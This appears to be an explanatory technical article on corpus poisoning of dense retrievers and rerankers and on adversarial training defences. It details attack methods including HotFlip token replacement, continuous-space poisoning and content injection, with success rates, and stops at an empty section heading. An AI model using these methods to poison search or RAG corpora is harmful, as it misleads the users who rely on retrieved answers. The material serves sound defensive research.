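# Adversarial training of dense retrievers and neural rankers against poisoned passages

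## How neural search scores passages and how poisoned passages exploit it

Neural search finds text by comparing learned numerical representations of queries and passages, whereas older search engines match keywords. It is used in web search and in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers a question from passages that a search model retrieves. Outsiders can write to many of the collections these systems search, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and the product listings of an online shop. An attacker can add a passage to such a collection and tune its wording until the search model ranks it near the top for questions it doesn't answer. One defence is adversarial training, in which developers produce such passages during training and penalise the model for scoring them highly.

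A neural search system often works in two stages. A dense retriever picks a short list of passages from the whole collection, and a neural ranker, or reranker, puts that list in order. The two models score passages differently, which affects how an attacker can attack each one.

### How retrievers and rerankers compute a score

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, described the basic design of a dense retriever. One neural network, $E_Q$, turns the query $q$ into a vector, and a second network, $E_P$, turns the passage $p$ into a vector of the same length (768 numbers in their model). The score is the dot product of the two:

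$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

The passage vector does not depend on the query, so an operator can compute it once and store it. Karpukhin and colleagues did this for 21 million Wikipedia passages. When a query arrives, the system encodes only the query and finds the stored vectors that score highest against it.

Some retrievers use cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. The difference matters for security because a plain dot product grows with the length of the passage vector, so a passage with an unusually long vector has an advantage for every query whose vector points in roughly the same direction.

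A reranker takes the query and the passage together as one input and outputs a single number. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, built theirs from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a score. Reading the two texts together allows a finer comparison, but the reranker can't compute scores before it has the query, and each pair requires a full pass through the network. Tamber and colleagues therefore reranked only the top 100 passages that their retriever returned from the 8.8-million-passage MS MARCO corpus.

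In such a pipeline, a poisoned passage reaches the reranker only if the retriever puts it on the short list. The reranker then removes some of these passages, but not necessarily many. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which describes an attack on RAG systems, adding a reranker lowered the attack's hit rate in the top ten results from 84.6% to 73.2%.

### The contrastive loss and its negatives

A training example for either model consists of a query, one relevant passage $p^+$ and $n$ passages $p^-_1, \dots, p^-_n$ that are not relevant. The usual loss is a softmax cross-entropy, also called the contrastive loss:

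$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\text{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

The fraction is the share of the total weight that falls on the relevant passage. With one negative, if the relevant passage scores 3 and the negative scores 1, the fraction is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If both score 3, the fraction is one half and the loss rises to 0.69. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the relevant passage's score and lower the negative scores.

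Almost any passage in a collection can serve as a negative, but the choice matters because easy negatives add almost nothing to the loss. A passage about volcanoes, for example, already scores low for a question about tax law. A hard negative is a non-relevant passage that the model has difficulty distinguishing from a relevant one. Karpukhin and colleagues found theirs with BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, by taking passages that shared most of the question's words but did not contain the answer. Their best model used one such passage per question, plus the relevant passages of all the other questions in the same training batch, which required almost no extra computation because the model had already encoded them. *Improving Dense Passage Retrieval with Multiple Positive Passages* (2025) starts from the same method. Tamber and colleagues instead gave each query seven negatives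 of its own and used none from the rest of the batch. For their retriever, they also divided the cosine scores by a temperature of 0.01, which magnifies small differences between scores that must lie between −1 and 1.

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of RAG attacks and defences, lists hard-negative training as a way to make a retriever more robust, and cites work in which carefully curated negatives helped under adversarial conditions. Ordinary hard negatives can only do so much, however, because they are passages that people wrote for normal purposes. The loss does not directly constrain the scores of word strings that no one would write, and an attacker can search among those strings.

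### Corpus poisoning

Corpus poisoning means inserting passages into the searched collection so that the model retrieves them for chosen queries. The attacker does not change the model's weights or training data. Data poisoning, in the strict sense, means tampering with the training examples so that the trained model is faulty. Papers do not always distinguish the two terms. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) uses "data poisoning" in its subtitle, although the attacker it describes can write only to the corpus. The distinction matters in practice because cleaning the training data is a remedy for data poisoning but does nothing against corpus poisoning.

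Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced the attack in its present form in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. Earlier work had edited a passage to change its rank for one query or a few. Zhong and colleagues wanted a handful of passages that would be retrieved for a broad range of queries, including ones the attacker had never seen.

The researchers began with the training queries of a public dataset, such as the 132,803 in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. They used a clustering algorithm to group queries with similar vectors, then generated one passage for each group. The attack started from a random passage of 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaced tokens one at a time, for 5,000 steps, to raise the passage's average similarity to the queries in the group. The researchers then inserted the passages into the corpus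 and ran a separate set of test queries. They counted the attack as successful on a query if at least one poisoned passage appeared in the top 20 results.

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) later reran the same code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table gives the top-20 success rates (%) on Natural Questions, with the original figure before the reproduced one.

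| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (trained without labelled data) | 84.2 / 80.1 | 98.1 / 97.2 | 99.4 / 99.2 |
| Contriever-ms (then fine-tuned on MS MARCO) | 0.5 / 48.4 | 52.5 / 84.0 | 80.9 / 96.0 |
| DPR-nq (trained on Natural Questions) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 1.3 | 18.8 / 7.0 |
| DPR-mul (trained on several datasets) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.6 / 7.0 | 28.3 / 24.4 |
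| ANCE (trained with labelled data) | 1.0 / 1.0 | 14.7 / 14.3 | 34.3 / 34.5 |

The reproduction supports the main finding, with one large exception. A single passage succeeded against Contriever-ms for 48.4% of queries, whereas Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.5%. Li and colleagues suspect a misprint in the original paper but had received no answer from Zhong and colleagues. The ranking of the other models is the same in both studies, and it shows how much the choice of retriever matters even without a defence. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, Zhong and colleagues succeeded on at least half of the test queries for every retriever, including the more resistant ones.

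The passages also worked outside the domain they were optimized for. Fifty passages optimized against Contriever on Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions in FiQA, a finance dataset. In another trial, the researchers began each passage with fixed misinformation and let the attack change only the remaining tokens. One such passage was retrieved for 11.7% of queries, and ten for 59.6%. Li and colleagues gave the attack no queries, only passages from the corpus to imitate. Against Contriever and Contriever-ms, poisoned passages amounting to 0.01% of the corpus (about six for FiQA's 57,638 passages) still succeeded for more than 80% of queries on two datasets.

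Vector length partly explains the attack's success. In the trials without queries on the ArguAna dataset of arguments, Li and colleagues found that poisoned passages aimed at Contriever had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. For Dragon+, a retriever that resisted the attack much better, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65. Zhong and colleagues found that capping the length of Contriever's passage vectors at 1.75 cut the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0.6%, but also lowered the model's top-20 accuracy on ordinary searches from 56.7% to 53.4%.

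Poisoned passages can also succeed when vector length does not affect the score. The retriever of Tamber and colleagues uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, and their attacks on it succeeded nearly every time. Each attack targeted one known query. Turning a passage's vector towards a single query is probably much easier than turning it towards hundreds at once, so an attacker targeting one query has less need of a long vector.

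BM25 was untouched: none of the passages built against Contriever reached its top 20. The weakness they exploit is in the learned vectors.

### The HotFlip rule

Text is hard to optimize because words cannot be changed by small amounts. An attacker could try every vocabulary entry at every position, but that may take hundreds of thousands of runs of the model. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a shortcut, used there to attack a model that sorted news articles by topic. One forward pass and one backward pass yield the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each input would raise the model's output fastest. The attacker can then use the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible replacement without running the model on any of them.

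Zhong and colleagues applied the idea to retrieval. Let $e_t$ be the vector of the token now in the passage $a$, and $e_{t'}$ the vector of a candidate to replace it. To a first approximation the score changes by

$$\Delta \approx (e_{t'} - e_t)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_t}\, \text{sim}(q,a)$$

At a given position, the current token contributes the same amount to every candidate's estimate, so their version omits that term and ranks candidates by $e_{t'}^{\top}\nabla_{e_t}\text{sim}(q,a)$.

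A toy case in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let the query vector be (1, 2), and let the passage have two tokens with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the passage encoder simply averages its tokens. The passage vector is then (0.5, 0.5) and the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. Each token makes up half of the average, so the gradient for the first token is half the query vector, (0.5, 1). There are three candidates to replace that token:

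| Candidate | Difference from (1, 0) | Estimated change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 + 1 = +0.5 | 2.0 |
| (2, −1) | (1, −1) | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 1.0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 + 1 = +1.0 | 2.5 |

The attacker picks (1, 1). In this example the estimates are exact because averaging is linear. A real encoder is far from linear, and the gradient shifts as soon as a token changes, so the attacker uses the estimates only to shortlist promising candidates. At each step, Zhong and colleagues chose a position at random, took the 100 candidates with the best estimates, computed the true similarity for each, and used the best one. Over 5,000 steps, they tested half a million candidates for one passage. Li and colleagues needed about four hours on one graphics processor to produce one passage this way, and cut the time to 15 minutes by replacing each batch of queries with its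 average vector.

HotFlip is a white-box attack because computing the gradient requires the model's weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Such an attacker can optimize passages against an available model and hope they work on the hidden one, but this has rarely succeeded so far. Zhong and colleagues saw success rates below 0.5% between closely related models and none between different families, and most of the transfers that Li and colleagues tried scored 0.0%. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, found that direct transfer is also largely ineffective against retrievers built on large language models, and that these retrievers withstand white-box poisoning better than older, smaller ones.

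This is only partly reassuring, because all the retrievers in the 2025 reproduction came from public repositories, and an attacker who knows that a service runs one of them unmodified can download the weights. Other attacks do not use gradients. Tamber and colleagues needed only the scores, which they raised by trial and error with random misspellings, duplicated words, and substitutes proposed by a separate language model. Content injection, the insertion of an unrelated sentence or the query itself into a passage, can work without any search for effective edits.

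### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on passages as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on passages after the worst alteration that the rules allow:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(q,p)}\Big[\max_{p' \in \mathcal{A}(p)} L(\theta; q, p')\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{A}(p)$ for the set of permitted alterations of the passage $p$, and $L$ for the loss. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the alteration that increases the loss the most. For a non-relevant passage under the contrastive loss, this is the alteration that raises its score the most. The developer then has to find weights that keep the loss low despite these alterations, which is the outer minimization. In practice, a procedure called the training attack alters the current passages at every training step, and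 the optimizer then updates the weights on the altered passages.

The formula leaves three choices open, and existing methods differ mainly in how they make them. One is which changes the attacker may make, such as shifting token vectors slightly, replacing a few tokens, inserting sentences, or rewriting the whole passage. A wider set of allowed changes covers more attacks but is harder to search.

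Adversarial training also has to approximate the worst case, since nobody can search all permitted texts at every training step. Most methods take one step that needs little compute and accept that an attacker who searches longer will find a more damaging text. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a news classifier this way, they made all their character changes at once, after a single backward pass, while the attacker in their test could search step by step. Adversarial training lowered that attacker's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%, and they attributed the remaining successes mainly to the stronger search.

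The developer's last choice is whether to apply the contrastive loss to the altered passages or add a separate penalty to the ordinary loss. In several of their methods, Tamber and colleagues add a penalty whenever an altered passage outscores its original. Kumar and colleagues use passages falsified by a language model as negatives and require the correct passage to outscore them by a fixed margin.

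### What counts as a successful attack

Nearly every study of these defences reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed, but studies differ in what they count as an attempt and as a success. The table compares three studies, with figures from each for models without adversarial training.

| Study | The attack | Success means | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamber and colleagues | Edits an irrelevant passage for one known query, in up to 512 steps | The edited passage ranks first | 100% (HotFlip on the retriever) |
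| Zhong and colleagues | Adds 50 passages tuned on other queries | At least one of them enters the top 20 | 18.8% to 99.4% (five retrievers, Natural Questions) |
| Kumar and colleagues | Adds language-model rewrites of correct passages | The poisoned passage outranks the correct one and misleads the answer | 2.9% to 10.1% (one retriever, Natural Questions) |

Suppose a poisoned passage ranks second for a query, the correct passage ranks third, and the language model gives the false answer. Zhong and colleagues would count the attack as a success, as would Kumar and colleagues, but Tamber and colleagues would count it as a failure. If the language model had answered correctly despite the poisoned passage, only Zhong and colleagues, who use the top-20 criterion, would count the attack as a success.

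Tamber and colleagues use the strictest of the three criteria, first place, but report the highest rate because their attacker works on one known query and tests 256 candidates at every step. They warn that a smaller search budget makes the same models look more robust than they are. Because a rate of 100% can't show that one model is harder to attack than another, they also record the average number of edits, counting a failed attempt as 512. HotFlip needed 16.2 edits on average against their retriever without adversarial training.

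The low rates in *RAGuard* should also be interpreted cautiously. Kumar and colleagues did not optimize their false passages against the retriever, and they note that this may understate the strength of real attacks. Each condition had a single training run and between 33 and 190 queries open to attack, which is probably why the rate was higher with 10% of the data poisoned (10.1%) than with 20% (2.9%).

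The criterion for success can vary even within one study. When Tamber and colleagues insert an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage, they count any rise in the score as a success, regardless of the passage's rank. By that measure, the attack succeeded 31.2% of the time against the same retriever. *SilentRetrieval* reports two success rates for one attack on one defended system, 67.3% for reaching the top ten results and 41.5% for its effect on the language model that reads them.

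## Training on perturbed token embeddings

The training attack that needs the least computation changes token embeddings instead of text. A neural network cannot process words directly, so its first layer looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a stored vector, the token embedding. In retrievers built on BERT, an early and widely used language model, the table has 30,522 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary. The rest of the network works only with these vectors, so a developer can shift them slightly during training without editing the words.

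The main reason to train on perturbed token embeddings is to avoid a slow search among texts. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) considered attacks that append a fixed number of tokens to a chat model's prompt. Ten tokens from BERT's vocabulary can form about 7 × 10⁴⁴ endings, so they let the attack shift the embeddings instead. An embedding can move in any direction by any amount, so the attack can follow the gradient directly. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that the method also needs no prior linguistic knowledge, such as a list of synonyms.

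### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest way to train a dense retriever on perturbed token embeddings uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015.

1. The developer runs a query, its relevant passage and the negatives through the model and computes the contrastive loss $L$.
2. A backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the token embeddings, $g = \nabla_E L$, where $E$ stands for all the embeddings in the example. It has one entry for each number in $E$.
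3. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every number by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$E' = E + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g)$$

4. The developer runs the shifted embeddings through the model, computes the loss again, and updates the weights to reduce it.

The toy passage used earlier to explain HotFlip has two tokens, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The query vector is (1, 2), and the score is 1.5. Suppose this passage is the only negative and the relevant passage scores 3, which gives a loss of 0.20. For each token of the negative, the gradient of the loss is about (0.09, 0.18). Both entries are positive, so with $\epsilon$ = 0.1 the tokens move to (1.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.1). This raises the score to 1.8 and the loss to 0.26. In the relevant passage, the same procedure moves the embeddings in the opposite direction, which lowers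 its score. The weight update then trains the model to separate the two perturbed passages.

Such small shifts can matter because their effects add up. *Adversarial Sampling and Training for Semi-Supervised Information Retrieval* (2018), an early application of adversarial training to document search, explains how. If part of a model computes the dot product of an input $x$ with weights $w$, then shifting the input by $\eta$ changes the result by $w^{\top}\eta$. When each coordinate shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the result increases by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With 768 coordinates, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and $\epsilon$ = 0.01, the result changes by about 0.77, although no coordinate moves by more than 0.01. Modern networks behave almost linearly over much of their range, so such a change can carry through to the final score.

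### FGSM in neural retrieval

Lupart and Clinchant (2023), in *A Study on FGSM Adversarial Training for Neural Retrieval*, applied the method to dense and sparse retrievers built on BERT. Sparse retrievers represent a text by weights on individual vocabulary terms. They trained both types with and without distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the scores of another, usually stronger model. FGSM training improved results for multiple retrievers on data like the training data, data from other domains, and queries with typos.

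Lupart and Clinchant describe these gains as improvements in both robustness and effectiveness. Malicious attacks were part of their motivation, but typos and unfamiliar domains are different problems from corpus poisoning. A typo is an accident in the query, not a change chosen to raise a particular passage's score, so a retriever could handle misspelled questions well and still rank a HotFlip passage first. Tamber and colleagues call the study the closest earlier work in retrieval, but class it as research on effectiveness rather than adversarial robustness.

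### One-step projected gradient descent

FGSM is a weak attack, and a model may learn to resist it but few other attacks. *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) retrained image classifiers on FGSM images and found that accuracy on those images came close to accuracy on the originals. The paper attributes this result to the simplicity of the attack, which only adds $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.

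Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches more thoroughly. It takes several small steps along the gradient and, whenever the total shift grows too large, pulls it back to the permitted size. Every step requires another forward and backward pass, which is why *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* calls PGD very inefficient for training models as large as BERT. Tamber and colleagues therefore take only one step. They start from a random shift $\delta_0$ inside an L2 ball of radius $\epsilon$, which is the set of all shifts whose ordinary Euclidean length is at most $\epsilon$. They then move it once along the gradient and project the result back into the ball:

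$$\delta_1 = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_0 + \alpha\, \nabla_{\delta} L(\theta; E + \delta_0)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ leaves a shift unchanged if it lies inside the ball, and otherwise shortens it to length $\epsilon$ without changing its direction. The model trains on the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss after the shift:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\theta; E) + L(\theta; E + \delta_1)$$

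In the toy passage, let the radius be 0.1 for each token and the random start for the first token be (0.06, −0.02). The gradient points along the query vector (1, 2), so a step of length 0.1 adds (0.045, 0.089). The sum, (0.105, 0.069), has length 0.126 and lies outside the ball, so projection shortens it to (0.083, 0.055). Unlike FGSM, which moves both coordinates equally, PGD can move further along the coordinate with the larger gradient. The random start also varies the shift from one round to the next.

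Tamber and colleagues shift the embedding of every token in the batch, including query tokens. The training attack can therefore alter queries and weaken relevant passages, which a poisoner who can only add passages to the corpus cannot do. Training against these shifts may help with typos, but it also prepares the model for changes that corpus poisoning never produces.

They trained each model at three radii. The table gives the loss on held-out examples, measured without any shift, and the average NDCG@10 across 12 test sets. NDCG@10 is a standard measure of ranking quality over the first ten results. Lower loss and higher NDCG@10 are better.

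| Model | Radius $\epsilon$ | Held-out loss | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | no PGD | 0.879 | 57.0 |
| Retriever | 0.0010 | 0.874 | 57.4 |
| Retriever | 0.0039 | 0.860 | 58.1 |
| Retriever | 0.0156 | 0.883 | 57.3 |
| Reranker | no PGD | 0.660 | 61.5 |
| Reranker | 0.0005 | 0.650 | 61.6 |
| Reranker | 0.0020 | 0.630 | 62.2 |
| Reranker | 0.0078 | 0.637 | 62.8 |

The results agree with Lupart and Clinchant's finding that shifting embeddings can improve ordinary search. PGD produced the highest average NDCG@10 of any training method in the study, for both the retriever and the reranker. But at the largest radius, the retriever's score on Natural Questions fell from 51.6 to 42.5, while its score on Climate-FEVER, a collection of claims about the climate, rose from 31.3 to 35.8. The reranker had no comparable drop.

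Tamber and colleagues chose the middle radius because it gave the lowest held-out loss, and set the other two around it. They therefore tuned the method for ordinary ranking rather than resistance to attack. A developer who cared mainly about poisoning might accept a larger radius, but the retriever's loss at a radius of 0.0156 was already slightly worse than without PGD.

### Why small shifts may not cover replaced tokens

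An attacker has to submit text, so they can only change whole tokens. Replacing a token swaps one row of the embedding table for another, and the rows are far apart compared with these radii. In BERT, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, found that the average distance to the three nearest neighbours was 0.77 for the 100 most frequent words and 1.30 for the rarest group of words. The largest radius in the retriever's training was 0.0156, about a fiftieth of the smaller distance. The comparison is approximate because Tamber and colleagues started from E5, a BERT-based retriever whose further training may have moved the embeddings, and because some pairs of words are closer together than average. But HotFlip can choose any token in the vocabulary, and it often chooses one that isn't a near neighbour.

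The gap widens as the attacker replaces more tokens. For example, suppose an attacker replaces 16 tokens in a 100-token passage, and each replacement moves an embedding by 1.0. Sixteen is roughly HotFlip's average against the retriever without adversarial training.

- The attacker's combined shift has length √16 × 1.0 = 4.
- If training moves all 100 tokens by the full radius of 0.0156, the combined shift has length √100 × 0.0156 = 0.156.

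The attacker's change is then about 26 times as large as any perturbation used in training. Tamber and colleagues do not state whether their radius applies to each token or to the text as a whole. If it applies to the whole text, the attacker's change is 256 times as large.

Direct evidence that shifted embeddings stay close to their original tokens comes from outside retrieval. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) applied one-step PGD with $\epsilon$ = 0.1 on six tasks and looked up the vocabulary token nearest to each shifted embedding. The nearest token was still the original one, even though the shifts substantially changed the model's internal representations. The radius of 0.1 isn't directly comparable with those in the table because embedding scales differ between models.

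Some of what a model learns from PGD may also protect it against inputs that no attacker could submit. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) notes that the points embedding-based training samples around a text do not correspond to words. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) concludes that a model can therefore fail on shifted embeddings and still withstand every real substitution, because there may be no words at the points where it fails.

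Another reason to expect incomplete protection is that retrievers may learn false associations for particular tokens. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) argues that text models learn such associations because the vocabulary is large and the training data limited. It treats this as a separate weakness from their oversensitivity to tiny shifts in embeddings, which resembles image models' oversensitivity to pixel changes. The argument concerns classifiers, but a retriever could acquire similar associations, for example if a rare token occurred mostly in relevant passages. Smoothing the scores around that token's embedding would leave the association in place, and an attacker could still exploit it by inserting the token.

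PGD training can still help against token replacement. If training halves the gradient, it also halves HotFlip's estimate of the gain from every replacement, including those with distant tokens. As long as the model stays roughly linear between the old embedding and the new one, the attacker gains about half as much from each replacement and needs more of them. The protection weakens where the model is smooth near each embedding but steep further away, and training inside a small ball doesn't prevent this.

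Experiments on other language models have found that this training gives some protection against attacks. *PerturbScore* (2023) cites work from 2021 in which gradient-based adversarial training helped defend against word substitutions. It also notes that researchers have rarely studied how shifts in embeddings relate to changes in text. Tamber and colleagues write that PGD-style training has often made chat models more robust to several families of attack, but somewhat less effective. Their own retriever gained little against HotFlip, which needed an average of 17.4 edits after training at the middle radius, compared with 16.2 before.

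### Turning shifted embeddings back into text

One way to close the gap is to search among embeddings and then convert the result into real words. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that does this and proposes using its output as training negatives. The attack works on the vectors that the encoder outputs for each token after processing the whole passage, whereas FGSM and PGD work on the encoder's input embeddings.

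The attack needs a reconstruction model, a second network that recovers the original tokens from these vectors. Li, Lupart and colleagues trained one for each of six retrievers on the MS MARCO passages. On Natural Questions passages, which the networks had not seen, they recovered between 97.8% and 99.2% of tokens. For each passage that the attacker wants to imitate, a small three-layer network then learns to shift the vectors so as to minimise

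$$L_{\text{attack}} = L_{\text{MSE}} - \min(L_{\text{CE}},\, 5)$$

The first term measures how far the vectors have moved, and the second measures how badly the reconstructed words match the original ones. Minimising the whole expression keeps the vectors close to those of the real passage while changing as many words as possible, and the cap of 5 prevents the second term from dominating. This produces a largely meaningless passage that the retriever places near the real one. The attacker needs the retriever's weights but no queries.

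Li, Lupart and colleagues tested the attack on SimLM, a dense retriever, by imitating the top result for each query. They counted a success when the poisoned passage outranked at least one relevant passage. This criterion is easy to meet on TREC DL 2019, a test set with about 95 relevant passages per query. The attack succeeded for 98.4% of queries there and HotFlip for 89.9%, but even random noise added to the vectors succeeded for 73.5%. On Natural Questions, which has about one relevant passage per query, the attack succeeded for 41.7% of queries, HotFlip for 55.7% and random noise for 6.3%. The new attack was roughly as effective as HotFlip and took about a quarter of the time.

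Its passages also looked more like ordinary language. Their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, averaged 189 on TREC DL 2019, compared with 6,033 for HotFlip. Filters that look for gibberish would therefore have more trouble finding them. As negatives in adversarial training, these passages cover a kind of poisoned text that HotFlip doesn't usually produce.

Li, Lupart and colleagues also ran a small trial of the defence. They took 7,000 pairs of queries and relevant passages from MS MARCO and generated one poisoned version of each passage. They fine-tuned SimLM with the usual contrastive loss, using the poisoned versions and the other passages in the batch as negatives. The attack's success rate fell on all six test datasets, with an average relative reduction of 7.9%, and average NDCG@10 rose by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reduction of that size would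 lower a success rate of 98.4% to about 90.6%, so most attacks would still succeed.

Li, Lupart and colleagues report no comparison with a model fine-tuned on the same 7,000 pairs without the poisoned passages, so some of the reduction could come from the additional fine-tuning. They also report no test of the fine-tuned model against HotFlip or any other attack. They called the experiment preliminary, and no larger trial seems to have appeared since.

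## Training on edited passages and inserted text

An attacker who poisons a corpus has to submit real text, so training on altered text may protect a model better than training on shifted embeddings. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' tests on a news classifier, training on text altered by HotFlip lowered the attacker's success rate to 69.32%, compared with 87.43% for training on shifted character embeddings. Training on random character changes barely helped (95.63%). The comparison somewhat favours HotFlip training because the attacker in the test also used HotFlip.

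Tamber and colleagues trained dense retrievers and rerankers on several kinds of altered text. Each training query came with one relevant passage and seven non-relevant ones, drawn from MS MARCO, Natural Questions and two other public datasets.

| Alteration | What the developer does | Passages altered | What the loss penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | Inserts, deletes or swaps characters, or duplicates, deletes or swaps words | All eight | A score above the original's |
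| HotFlip | Replaces one token, using the gradient to choose it | All eight | A score above the original's |
| Inserted sentence | Adds an unrelated sentence | All eight | A score above the original's |
| Inserted query | Adds the query itself | Non-relevant only | A score above the relevant passage's |
| Paraphrase | Has a language model reword the passage | All eight | Any difference from the original's score |

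Inserted sentences and inserted queries belong to one training method, content injection. The other rows are separate methods.

### A penalty for outscoring the original

Let $s(q,d)$ be the score that the model gives passage $d$ for query $q$, and let $d'$ be the altered passage. For edits and inserted sentences, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + w \cdot \max\big(0,\; s(q,d') - s(q,d)\big)^2$$

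Here $L$ is the ordinary contrastive loss on the unaltered passages, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty, a squared hinge. The penalty is zero unless the altered passage scores higher than the original, in which case it is proportional to the square of the gain.

A developer could instead add the altered passages to the contrastive loss as extra negatives, but small gains in similarity would barely change the loss. Suppose the retriever gives the relevant passage a cosine similarity of 0.80 and a non-relevant passage 0.62, and one HotFlip replacement raises the non-relevant passage to 0.65. After division by the temperature of 0.01, the relevant passage still leads by 15, so the altered passage adds only about 0.0000003 to the loss. Yet seven such gains would rank it above the relevant passage. The hinge penalty compares the altered passage with its original, so it penalizes the 0.03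 gain immediately. At a weight of 512, which Tamber and colleagues used for HotFlip, the penalty is 512 × 0.03² = 0.46.

Using altered copies of the relevant passage as extra negatives would also be wrong. A relevant passage with a typo is still relevant, but the contrastive loss would train the model to score it as far below the original as possible.

The penalty is one-sided, covering only score increases, because many edits make a passage worse. Deleting "not" from "caffeine is not a narcotic" reverses the answer, and the model should be able to lower the score without being penalized. Penalizing decreases would also add little protection against corpus poisoning, since the attacker benefits only when a poisoned passage's score goes up.

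However, the penalty does not stop the model from scoring altered text too low. A retriever could reduce the penalty by giving lower scores to every passage with a misspelling, including honest forum posts. The contrastive loss counteracts this only if some relevant training passages contain misspellings.

### Why the retriever's weights are so large

Tamber and colleagues chose weights for the retriever that look extreme next to those for the reranker. The table gives their middle settings. The third column converts the retriever's weights to the scale of the scores in its contrastive loss.

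| Training method | Retriever $w$ | Retriever $w$, converted | Reranker $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | 65,536 ($2^{16}$) | 6.6 | 2 |
| HotFlip | 512 ($2^{9}$) | 0.05 | 2 |
| Content injection | 1,024 ($2^{10}$) | 0.10 | 32 |
| Paraphrase | 2,048 ($2^{11}$) | 0.20 | 0.125 |

The retriever's scores are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so a single edit can change them only slightly. A gain of 0.01 squares to 0.0001, negligible next to the retriever's ordinary loss of about 0.88. A weight of 65,536 raises this to a penalty of about 6.6. For a gain of 0.001, the penalty is only 0.066 with the same weight. The reranker's scores are unbounded. If an edit raises one of them by 1, the square is also 1, and a weight of 2 gives a penalty of 2.

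Dividing by the temperature of 0.01 turns a cosine gain of 0.01 into a gain of 1 in the contrastive loss. The penalty seems to use the cosine before this division, since otherwise the penalty for the same gain would be 65,536. Because of the division, a weight on the raw cosine is equivalent to a weight 10,000 times smaller on the divided scores.

Even so, the retriever's weight for character and word edits is 128 times its weight for HotFlip, probably because these edits are made without the gradient and usually change the score very little, while HotFlip picks the token with the largest estimated gain. The penalty squares the gain, so a gain ten times smaller needs a weight a hundred times larger to produce the same penalty.

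Tamber and colleagues considered ordinary ranking performance when choosing the middle weights, as they did for the middle PGD radius. They then trained with weaker and stronger weights, such as $2^{14}$ and $2^{18}$ for the retriever's character edits.

### One edit per passage

In HotFlip training, the developer computes the gradient of the score, replaces one token in each passage, scores the altered passage and adds the penalty. Training with character edits also uses a single step. The attacker in the tests, by contrast, can try up to 131,072 candidates for one passage.

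Training against the full attack would be impractical. Tamber and colleagues used batches of 128 training examples, which contain 1,024 passages. Attacking every passage at full strength could require computing 134 million scores before one weight update. The developer couldn't reuse stored results, because a replacement that raises the score under the old weights may not raise it after an update. Li and colleagues trace most of HotFlip's running time to accumulating gradients over pairs of queries and passages, and suggest that their faster version could supply negatives for training.

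Ebrahimi and colleagues changed 20% of the characters in each training text at once, a share they chose by checking accuracy on held-out texts. They left out insertions and deletions, which took longer to generate. Making many changes from one gradient trains the model on texts further from ordinary ones, but the estimates of each change's effect become less reliable because each change alters the gradient for the others. A single replacement avoids this problem but limits training to passages one edit away from normal ones.

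HotFlip is the only text alteration that uses the gradient to look for a harmful change. The developer makes character edits and inserts sentences without the gradient, so these methods replace the inner maximization of adversarial training with something closer to random sampling. Many samples have no effect on the loss. For example, inserted sentences raised the score in less than a third of tests on the retriever that had no adversarial training, so most would probably add no penalty at first.

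### Inserted sentences

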